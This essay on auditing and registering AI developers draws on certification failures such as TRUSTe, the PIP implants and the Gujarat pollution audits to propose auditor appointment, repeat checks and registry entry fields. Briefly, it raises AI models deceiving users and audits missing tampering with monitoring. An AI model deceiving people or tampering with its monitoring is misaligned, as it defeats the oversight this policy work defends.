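Websites kept paying for the TRUSTe seal even though it was a poor guide to which sites to trust. Edelman suggests that some users were slow to learn this. TRUSTe's founders were reputable companies, and their good name made the seal valuable to the less reputable sites that joined later. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. A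 register of AI developers could also become less reliable if it began with famous companies and later admitted weaker ones on easier terms.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 yearly reviews it had promised between 2006 and January 2013, while sites kept displaying seals that looked current. TRUSTe said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The company settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and the final order prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015).

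The payment works out at less than $200 per skipped review. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, consumer groups called this far too low to deter anyone, but the FTC replied that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. Both points are reasonable, though a certifier has little financial reason to carry out a review if it risks losing only the fee by skipping it.

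### Do labels change how people treat AI?

For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others in Switzerland. They found that labels could increase people's trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. Labels also eased concerns about privacy and data protection. Other experiments have found that seeing a labelled AI system makes people trust unlabelled ones less, so a popular label could harm a careful developer that hasn't applied for it.

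*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, which rose only among people who already trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but understood these least. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the two biggest influences on trust seemed to be a responsible authority behind the label and personal experience of using AI systems.

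*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stronger evidence produces more trust. The 520 participants, all in Germany, imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it a financial adviser should invest. One group read about an AI adviser with no quality label. A second group's AI adviser had a certificate from TÜV, which Germans know from car inspections, and a third group's had a mathematical proof that it would work correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser.

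| AI adviser | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |

The differences between these groups were small enough to be due to chance. Participants had read that the certificate covered standards and processes and did not ensure that the AI worked correctly. This could have led them to value the proof more than the certificate, but they trusted the adviser almost equally with either one. The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better, though few could have followed it. Trust depended much more on whether the investment later made or lost money.

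This experiment is the most relevant to a register, and it suggests that people's trust doesn't closely follow the strength of the evidence behind a label. But the money was imaginary, and none of the experiments let people use good and bad AI systems under the same label for long enough to learn which was which. A hospital's purchasing department might also read a certificate more carefully than someone filling in an online survey.

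What people say about an AI system may also differ from how they respond to it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system designed to flatter them. Those who saw a warning about the flattery rated the system as slightly less trustworthy and objective than those who saw no label, but the warnings had little effect on how far its advice influenced them. Although the study tested warnings rather than certificates, its result is a good reason for researchers to measure what buyers do as well as what they say.

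### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

TÜV is the name of several separate German testing companies. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, began certifying the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in 1997. A valid certificate allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on its implants.

PIP's documents described a medical silicone gel from an approved supplier, but the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Surgeons noticed that PIP implants ruptured unusually often, and French government inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

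As PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system, examine the implant's design documents and visit the company periodically. The law allowed surprise visits and product tests but did not routinely require them. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and always gave notice. It never looked at PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants. PIP's staff removed the evidence before the visits. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered employees to hide the truth from TÜV.

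A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013. Courts found it much harder to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was responsible too:

- In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. If it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, however, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
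- Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected a claim by a woman who had received the implants. In 2020, in a health insurer's case, the same court held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients for failing in its duties.
- In France, after several conflicting judgments, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The main cause was PIP's deception, but the audit also made deception easy. PIP made most of its implants with its own gel, so its purchases of the approved gel must have been too small for its output. An auditor who compared the two might have noticed the gap, and a laboratory test of an implant taken from a hospital shelf could have exposed the fraud without PIP's cooperation.

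An AI developer could hide a failed safety test even more easily than PIP hid containers of silicone. Only AAL-4, the deepest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, is meant to rule that out.

### A safety certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi that made jeans for the German retailer KiK. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate for SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. The Italian certifier RINA, which was accredited for this work, issued the certificate and relied on a local company for the inspection.

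Many workers died because the windows were barred and some of the exits were locked. In 2020 a Pakistani court found that the fire was arson, linked to an attempt to extort money from the owners, and sentenced two men to death. RINA denied responsibility for the deaths.

Checking for locked exits is among the simplest jobs in a fire-safety inspection. No auditor could have been expected to predict arson, but locked exits are just as deadly in an accidental fire. The factory's managers may have deceived the auditors by unlocking the doors for their visit, but window bars are much harder to hide. Unlike PIP's gel, the danger was visible to anyone who walked around the building, which suggests that a lenient or superficial audit was the more important cause.

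Accreditation didn't prevent the failure either, because the accreditation body didn't have to visit this factory. A foreign buyer who checked that the certificate was genuine and the certifier was accredited would have found nothing wrong.

### Delve and LiteLLM

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of supplying customers with fake security certificates. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits such as SOC 2. According to Inc., the writer alleged that Delve produced identical audit reports, fabricated evidence and sent work to unaccredited firms overseas. Some customers, including the AI companies Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to competitors.

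Delve denied the allegations. It attributed the similar reports to standard templates and said that independent auditors, whom customers could choose, issued the final reports. Its chief executive said that an attacker had stolen and misrepresented company data, but admitted that Delve "grew too fast" and had fallen short of its own standard, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. The company promised new auditors and free repeat audits. Y Combinator, the investor that had helped launch Delve, cut ties with the company.

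A customer could not have settled the dispute by reading one of these reports. Templates are common in this business, so similar wording proves little. Convincing evidence of a security measure also looks the same on paper whether or not the measure exists.

LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to more than 100 AI models, advertised a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of its software, designed to steal passwords and cloud credentials. The malicious versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. Developers download the software more than three million times on a typical day, according to TechInformed. LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner it used in preparing releases, and found that permanent passwords in its release system had made the damage worse.

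TechCrunch had reported that Delve handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, and LiteLLM announced after the attack that it would get certified again through a different company. No published evidence shows that a bad audit caused the breach. A thorough auditor might have objected to the permanent passwords, but attackers also break into companies with honest certificates, and an audit completed months earlier couldn't have detected a scanner compromised in March.

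### Six causes of false assurance

A listing can mislead buyers for at least six reasons, and each needs a different check. The table applies them to Fernhill, the invented developer, and its hospital customer.

| Cause | Example | How the hospital group could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The audit covered Fernhill's coding model | Read the scope on the certificate |
| Stale result | Fernhill has replaced the model since the audit | Ask when testing took place and what has changed |
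| Lenient auditor | The auditor accepted a safety policy that staff ignore | Read the full report for faults and evidence of testing |
| Deceived auditor | Fernhill hid a failed test | Look for evidence from outside the audit, such as incident reports |
| Forged certificate | Fernhill altered another company's certificate | Ask the certifier |
| Reader who takes "listed" for "safe" | The hospital doesn't check the letters because Fernhill is certified | Find out what the standard requires of the product |

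Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends several of these questions to companies that rely on SOC 2 reports. It also suggests being suspicious if an auditor reports no incidents at dozens or hundreds of clients.

Lenient and deceived auditors both raise the share of careless firms that pass. If that share reaches 90%, the same as for careful firms, a listing doesn't help buyers distinguish between the two, as the first row of the probability table shows. But the two problems need different solutions. Reading the same documents more strictly would help with a lenient auditor, but it would have done nothing at PIP, where the company deceived its auditor with false documents. That auditor needed evidence that the company couldn't prepare in advance.

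An audit with a narrow scope can mislead buyers even when the auditor does everything right. In the TRUSTe case, a site could follow its published privacy policy and still flood visitors with email. The finding might be accurate about what the auditor checked without covering what the buyer wants to know.

An accurate audit finding becomes less reliable as it ages. Suppose a strict audit produces a list on which 95% of developers are careful, and each year a tenth of the careful ones become careless. After two years, only 77% of the listed developers are careful, about the same as on a new list from the lenient audit. The register would not show this decline unless somebody had updated it.

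Forgery bypasses the audit. When face masks were scarce in 2020, some sellers circulated fake European certificates, including some that named real certifiers. A stricter standard can't prevent forgery, but of the six problems it is the easiest for a buyer to catch, because the buyer can ask the certifier whether it issued the certificate.

A buyer can misread an entry even when it is genuine, current and based on an excellent audit. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. If 70% of developers in the market are careful, one picked at random has a 4.4% chance, while one on the strict list has about a 2.4% chance. That reduction is large enough to justify preferring listed suppliers, but a hospital group with 50 of them should still expect about one serious incident a year.

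## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

TRUSTe and TÜV Rheinland both earned their fees from the companies they certified. Most auditors are paid this way, which gives them a reason to be lenient, because a client that fails an audit can hire another auditor next time.

### Why a strict auditor loses clients

Suppose five firms can put Fernhill, an invented developer, on a register. Four would refuse if Fernhill had released a model before finishing its safety tests, but the fifth would overlook it. Fernhill needs only one firm's approval, so it hires the fifth. Other developers with something to hide do the same, and the strict firms have to relax or lose business. The most lenient firm then decides in practice who gets listed, even though the written standard hasn't changed.

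Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears the same could happen with AI audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Some evidence suggests that money affects ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies had more business at stake.

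A good reputation can have the opposite effect. If the register names each auditor, buyers can favour developers that a strict auditor has passed. But buyers can't tell from a list of passes which auditors are strict.

In AI, an auditor may need the developer's goodwill even if it doesn't need the money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be careful if they hope to be invited again. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, depends less on developers' goodwill. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Redwood said that being shut out by developers would be a setback but wouldn't threaten its existence. However, an outsider without access can't examine unreleased models.

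Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe less obvious ties between assessors and developers. An assessor may rely on one developer for most of its contracts, and its staff may hold shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later. They cite Arthur Andersen as a warning, because it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

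### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting types of factory there have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator.

The rules already included several safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000,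 so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 of these at random to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
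- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the 20% chance, but the colleges didn't announce their visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

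Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could check the auditors' honesty in both groups.

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

The readings for airborne particles show how the auditors had been cheating. In factories under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of readings as above the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit:

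| | Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Colleges' readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors seem to have invented numbers that were good enough to pass but not so good that they looked suspicious. The new system greatly reduced this but didn't end it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came mainly from the change in incentives, not from better firms joining the experiment.

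About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a factory could cut its pollution substantially and still exceed the limit. Part of the result comes from a few extreme readings, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

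The cuts came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Honest reports changed a factory's behaviour when it had reason to fear punishment, which fits how the regulator treated violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

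Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the new system as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. They estimated the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges.

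### What carries over to AI

Under the old rules in Gujarat, auditors had to be qualified, could not work for the same factory for too long and could be removed for dishonesty. But the factory still chose and paid its auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Lawmakers are now writing similar rules for AI, and Illinois and California also let each developer choose and pay its own auditor. The Gujarat experiment is a strong reason to doubt that independence rules alone will be enough.

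Repeat measurement is harder to copy for AI tests. An engineering college could go back to the same pipe and measure the same chemical in the same way. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make AI test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together. If a second team gets a different score, the first team may have been dishonest, or it may have tested differently.

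Checks of a company's records are easier to repeat, and a second auditor can also rerun a saved test on a saved version of the model. Accuracy bonuses could work for these checks, but they would be a bad way to pay people who attack a model to find new weaknesses, because two teams that earned more for matching each other would both stick to the obvious attacks.

The market for AI evaluation is also much smaller than Gujarat's audit market, which had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment, all trained for the same job. The handful of AI evaluators have different specialities, so a random draw might send experts in biological weapons to examine Fernhill's computer security.

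Even a fully independent auditor achieves little if its task is too narrow. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The centre also wants audits to examine incentives inside AI companies. Fernhill's auditor might ask whether managers earn a bonus for releasing a model on time, which testing the model couldn't reveal. Whoever appoints the auditor should therefore also set the minimum scope, or the developer could regain much of its influence by limiting what the auditor examines.

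### Four ways to appoint an AI auditor

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through a shared fee | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from those with a licence | Usually the developer | The government body that grants licences |
| Government audits | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Legislators and courts |
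| Embedded assessors | The developer | The developer or the assessor's own funders | Mostly readers of its published reports |

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), proposes the arrangement closest to the Gujarat system. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and act as a neutral go-between that assigns auditors to audits. Fernhill could no longer drop an auditor for being strict, and the auditor would be paid regardless of what it found. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooling money to pay evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

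The scheme's weak point is that membership is optional. Fernhill couldn't fire its auditor, but it could threaten to leave. If five developers shared the costs equally, each departure would remove a fifth of the income, so the clearinghouse might hesitate to upset any of them. Congress could solve this by making the fee compulsory, or government buyers could refuse to deal with developers that stayed out. Choosing auditors at random from those with the right speciality would avoid most of the mismatches that a simple lottery would cause.

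American accounting already has a compulsory levy, but it funds only the supervision of auditors, and companies still choose and pay their own. Listed companies and brokers will provide $306 million of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's $362 million budget for 2026, according to the SEC (2026), the financial regulator that approves it. An overseer can also become less demanding. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that in June the board proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms must have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. A clearinghouse for AI would need protection from similar weakening, perhaps by having its minimum checks written into law.

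Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, prefers a market of licensed verifiers. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes how this would have worked under a June 2026 draft federal bill, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. Verifiers licensed by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have overseen frontier models continuously. If a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the verifier would have notified the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could then have gone to court.

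Competition could encourage verifiers to develop better tests and hire scarce experts faster than a government department can. But if developers choose their own verifier, competition also rewards leniency. A verifier's duty to notify attorneys general helps only if its audits are thorough enough to find problems. Licensing therefore has to be the main safeguard against lenient audits, and the licensing body would need to inspect the audits a verifier carries out instead of relying on its application. Fathom has spent two years developing this model and has hoped to become a certifier, so it isn't a neutral judge of these risks.

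### When the government should do the audit

Under both of those arrangements, private firms do the auditing. Stein and colleagues propose three steps for deciding when a public body should do it instead. Policymakers first ask how critical the audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to verify the company's claims and how sensitive the information is. They then ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Finally, they choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

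In the nine systems studied, governments were heavily involved in auditing aircraft safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Private parties did most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where there are many more audits, the potential harm is lower and the information is less sensitive.

Stein and colleagues apply the same criteria to AI and conclude that governments should run the most sensitive model tests and leave most other audits to supervised private firms. This division is sensible because it reserves the most independent auditors for the work where a lenient auditor could do the most damage.

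Staffing is the main obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that examining a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen people, and government has to recruit them from the same small group that companies recruit from. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

A government auditor does not depend on the developer for money, but it can face political pressure. According to The Next Web, the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after choosing him to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reportedly because of his connection to a company the administration was fighting. Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job. An administration that can remove a director this easily could also press one to be lenient with a favoured company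 or harsh with a rival. Fixed terms for directors and a duty to publish audit results would make such pressure harder to apply.

### Assessors who depend on their host

Embedded assessors, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, avoid much of the access problem as long as the developer welcomes them. But the developer decides whom to admit and can usually decline to renew the arrangement. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the leading companies endorsed the idea in the autumn of 2026 without having settled who would fund the assessors, how much they would see or whom they would report to. Working inside the company also doesn't prove that an assessor investigated thoroughly, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out.

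People who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's views. Some researchers on financial auditing have argued that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed, which is some reason for optimism. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, so they had less opportunity to grow close to the staff.

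In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to rely on evaluators with full editorial control over their reports, and to give several groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. Having several groups would help a lot, because a developer that dropped one of three evaluators after a critical report could still be criticized by the other two, and outsiders would notice the departure. California's governor also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would weaken a developer's threat to shut evaluators out, especially if a third party chose the evaluators.

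Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will run voluntary tests as a show for the public. Her concern seems more serious, because a company with a legal duty has to open its files even if it is uncooperative.

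### How often to repeat an audit

Repeat audits deter leniency only if an auditor has enough to lose. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients of equal value and knows that one of them, Fernhill, will leave if it gets a bad report. An honest auditor keeps *n* − 1 clients. A lenient auditor keeps all *n*, unless a repeat audit exposes it and it loses its licence and every client. If *q* is the chance of exposure, the lenient auditor can expect to keep *n*(1 − *q*) clients. Honesty pays better when *n* − 1 is greater than *n*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to:

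**q > 1/n**

The table assumes that each repeat audit has a 50% chance of exposing a lenient report.

| Clients | Chance of exposure needed | Share of audits to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

An auditor that specialises in frontier developers might have only two to five clients, so checking a fifth of its audits, as in Gujarat, would not be enough. Repeating 40% of full audits at $1 million each would add $400,000 to the average cost of an audit. Rechecking only a few important findings from every audit, chosen at random after the auditor has submitted its report, would be cheaper.

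If auditors are assigned centrally and Fernhill can't drop its own, the auditor loses nothing by giving it a bad report, and even a small chance of exposure favours honesty. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about their own system, whose parts would each have been weaker alone. Random checks do little if clients still reward leniency, and assigning auditors at random doesn't help much unless the fee covers a proper audit.

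### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation forces a company to change its auditor after a set number of years. An auditor that has to leave anyway loses less by being strict in its last year, and its successor may notice what it missed. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because factories also chose the next auditor. After Enron, the United States considered compulsory rotation for the auditors of listed companies but did not adopt it, although three former heads of the SEC supported it.

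Rotating auditors often would be wasteful in AI, where an assessor may need months to understand a developer's internal systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year where auditors need that kind of preparation. Fernhill could keep one firm for three years, for example, while the clearinghouse brings in a second firm each year to examine one subject from scratch. That would preserve most of the first firm's knowledge and still give it a reason to be careful.

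A cooling-off period stops auditors from taking a job with a company they have just audited. California considered a 12-month ban and dropped it. A ban would remove an obvious temptation, but a long one could drive away the experts auditing most needs, since nearly all the other good jobs are at the companies under audit. A reasonable compromise would be a one-year ban for those who lead an audit or sign the report, with disclosure for everyone else. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that former employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so an auditing firm should keep those people off audits of that company until they can.

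### Liability and protection for people who speak up

The threat of a lawsuit gives auditors another reason to be careful, even if the supervisor is weak. But it also makes them less willing to answer some questions. Auditors who could be liable for false assurance need criteria with nearly yes-or-no answers, according to a comment cited in *Independent Evaluations*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy. An auditor can safely confirm that Fernhill's safety committee met in May, but would be much more reluctant to say whether the model might deceive its users, which is what the hospital group and everyone else would like to know.

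The FRONTIER Act would go to the other extreme and protect licensed verifiers from claims over ordinary carelessness. A better rule might hold auditors liable for recklessness, such as reporting a test they never ran, and cap their liability for ordinary carelessness at a multiple of their fee. They could insure against a capped loss, and injured people would still have a claim. Auditors shouldn't lose a case just because a sincere judgement turned out to be wrong, since they would then stop making judgements.

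Employees can expose a deception that an auditor would miss. At the implant maker PIP, staff hid the evidence before each inspection, so any of them could have told the auditor where to look. An AI developer's staff may likewise know about a failed test that doesn't appear in the files, but they need to be able to tell the auditor about it without losing their jobs.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, employees who are afraid to speak could withhold useful information from assessors.

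Developers have secrets worth protecting, so a right for employees to tell anyone anything would be too broad. A law could instead let employees give any relevant information to the company's appointed auditor, who already has a duty of confidentiality, and make it illegal to punish them for doing so. Fernhill would then have to assume that the auditor might hear about a hidden test from someone who had worked on it.

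Researchers whom no developer has hired can also expose a lenient audit by finding faults in a product that has passed. Speakers at a 2024 workshop called for legal protection, or "safe harbours", for this work, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Software security already has channels for reporting flaws, and some companies pay people who report them. Independent researchers can't see inside Fernhill, but neither the company nor its auditor can decide what they test.

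## What an entry should state, and when it should be removed

Most buyers will see only the entry, however carefully a register appoints and pays its auditors. The entry therefore has to show how deeply the auditor looked, what the auditor found and whether the finding still applies.

### How deep the four levels go

Brundage and colleagues set out what each of their four AI Assurance Levels involves:

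| Level | Usual length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | The responses of one system in several versions, and a few internal documents about it | Abilities that only skilled probing brings out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months | Part of the inner workings of key models, samples of training records, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs, long-running concealment |
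| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The full inner workings of every model, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring, and compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Completely new ways of cheating, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

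At AAL-1, the auditor found no glaring problems but took most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relied mainly on evidence it gathered itself. Audits at either level can catch carelessness but are poor at catching fraud, so a developer as deceptive as the implant maker PIP could pass either. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who thinks the company would cheat at every opportunity shouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for people that sceptical, and Brundage and colleagues suggest governments might need it to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

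"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, described only AAL-1 as immediately achievable. It expected AAL-2 by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. Its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, early and late 2027, were tentative and assumed large investments. METR's staff at Anthropic appear to have some of the access that AAL-2 requires, but an AAL-2 audit also involves repeating a sample of the company's own tests and checking that the audited model is the one customers use.

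Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues give very uncertain estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer, pays for an AAL-1 audit, a competitor pays for AAL-2, and the register marks both as "certified". The hospital group can't tell from the register that nobody compared Fernhill's documents with what its staff do. The competitor has spent perhaps twice as much for the same label, so next year it will be tempted to buy the cheaper audit.

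Printing the level next to the word would fix this, but readers could easily mistake the level for a safety grade. An auditor working at AAL-3 could still conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible, so the entry has to give the result and the level separately.

### An entry for Fernhill

This is how Fernhill's entry might look on 1 September 2028. The auditor and the standard are invented too.

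| Field | Fernhill's entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Fernhill Models Ltd. Does not include its subsidiary Fernhill Code Ltd | A subsidiary trading on its parent's certificate |
| Standard | Frontier Developer Safety Standard, version 2.1 | A pass against an older, easier version looking like a pass against the current one |
| Result | Requirements met, apart from one open finding | Readers taking the assurance level for the result |
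| Models covered | Fern 4, version of 12 June 2028, with its normal safeguards switched on | Buyers applying the result to another model, or to this one without safeguards |
| Internal uses covered | Coding agents that Fernhill's researchers use | A clean public product hiding risks inside the company |
| Audit dates | 6 March to 30 June 2028. Model testing ended on 23 June | Readers mistaking the date of listing for the date of the audit |
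| Assurance level | AAL-2 for Fern 4 and company practices, AAL-1 for the coding agents | A deep audit of one area lending credit to a shallow audit of another |
| Auditor and approval | Alder Audits, accredited for model testing and information security until May 2030. Paid from a shared fund | Unqualified auditors, and hidden financial ties |
| Exclusions | Training data (not in the agreed scope). Two cancelled training runs (Fernhill refused access) | A narrow scope passing for a full one |
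| Open findings | Grade 3 of 5: no written reasons for two of nine release decisions. Fernhill must correct this by 30 September 2028 | A pass hiding known faults |
| Expiry | Company practices: 30 June 2029. Fern 4: when Fernhill replaces or materially changes it, and by 31 December 2028 at the latest | Old results looking current |
| Status history | Listed 14 July 2028. Suspended 4 August after Fernhill changed the safeguards without telling the auditor. Restored 18 August after new tests | A company erasing its record by fixing the latest problem |

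An entry like this would fit on one page and would include details missing from Anthropic's STAR Registry listing, such as who issued the certificate and when it expires. Most hospital managers would still read only the top, so the first sentence should give the essentials: "Fern 4 met the standard at AAL-2, with one open finding and one refusal of access." A second sentence should disclaim endorsement, as California's laws do.

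The exclusions field should give reasons because they can differ in important ways. Training data is missing because nobody asked for it, but the two cancelled runs are missing because Fernhill refused to provide them. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to give the reason for each exclusion. They also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise Fernhill could get a better audit result by hiding a bad finding than by disclosing it.

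### Findings that the public can't read

Suppose Alder Audits discovers that an engineer can get around the approval system that protects Fernhill's model weights. The full report has to explain how, so that Fernhill can fix the flaw and another auditor can check the work, but publishing that explanation would help anyone trying to steal the weights.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. The public version of a finding might read: "A serious weakness in the protection of model weights was found in April and fixed in May. The auditor retested it in June. The method is withheld for security."

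A sensible rule would let a company withhold how a weakness works, but not that the auditor found one, how serious it was or whether it remains open. Unfixed weaknesses need more care, because even an entry as brief as "open weakness in weight storage" shows a thief where to look. The register could list such a finding under a broad heading like "information security" and publish the rest once the company fixes the weakness or 90 days pass, whichever comes first.

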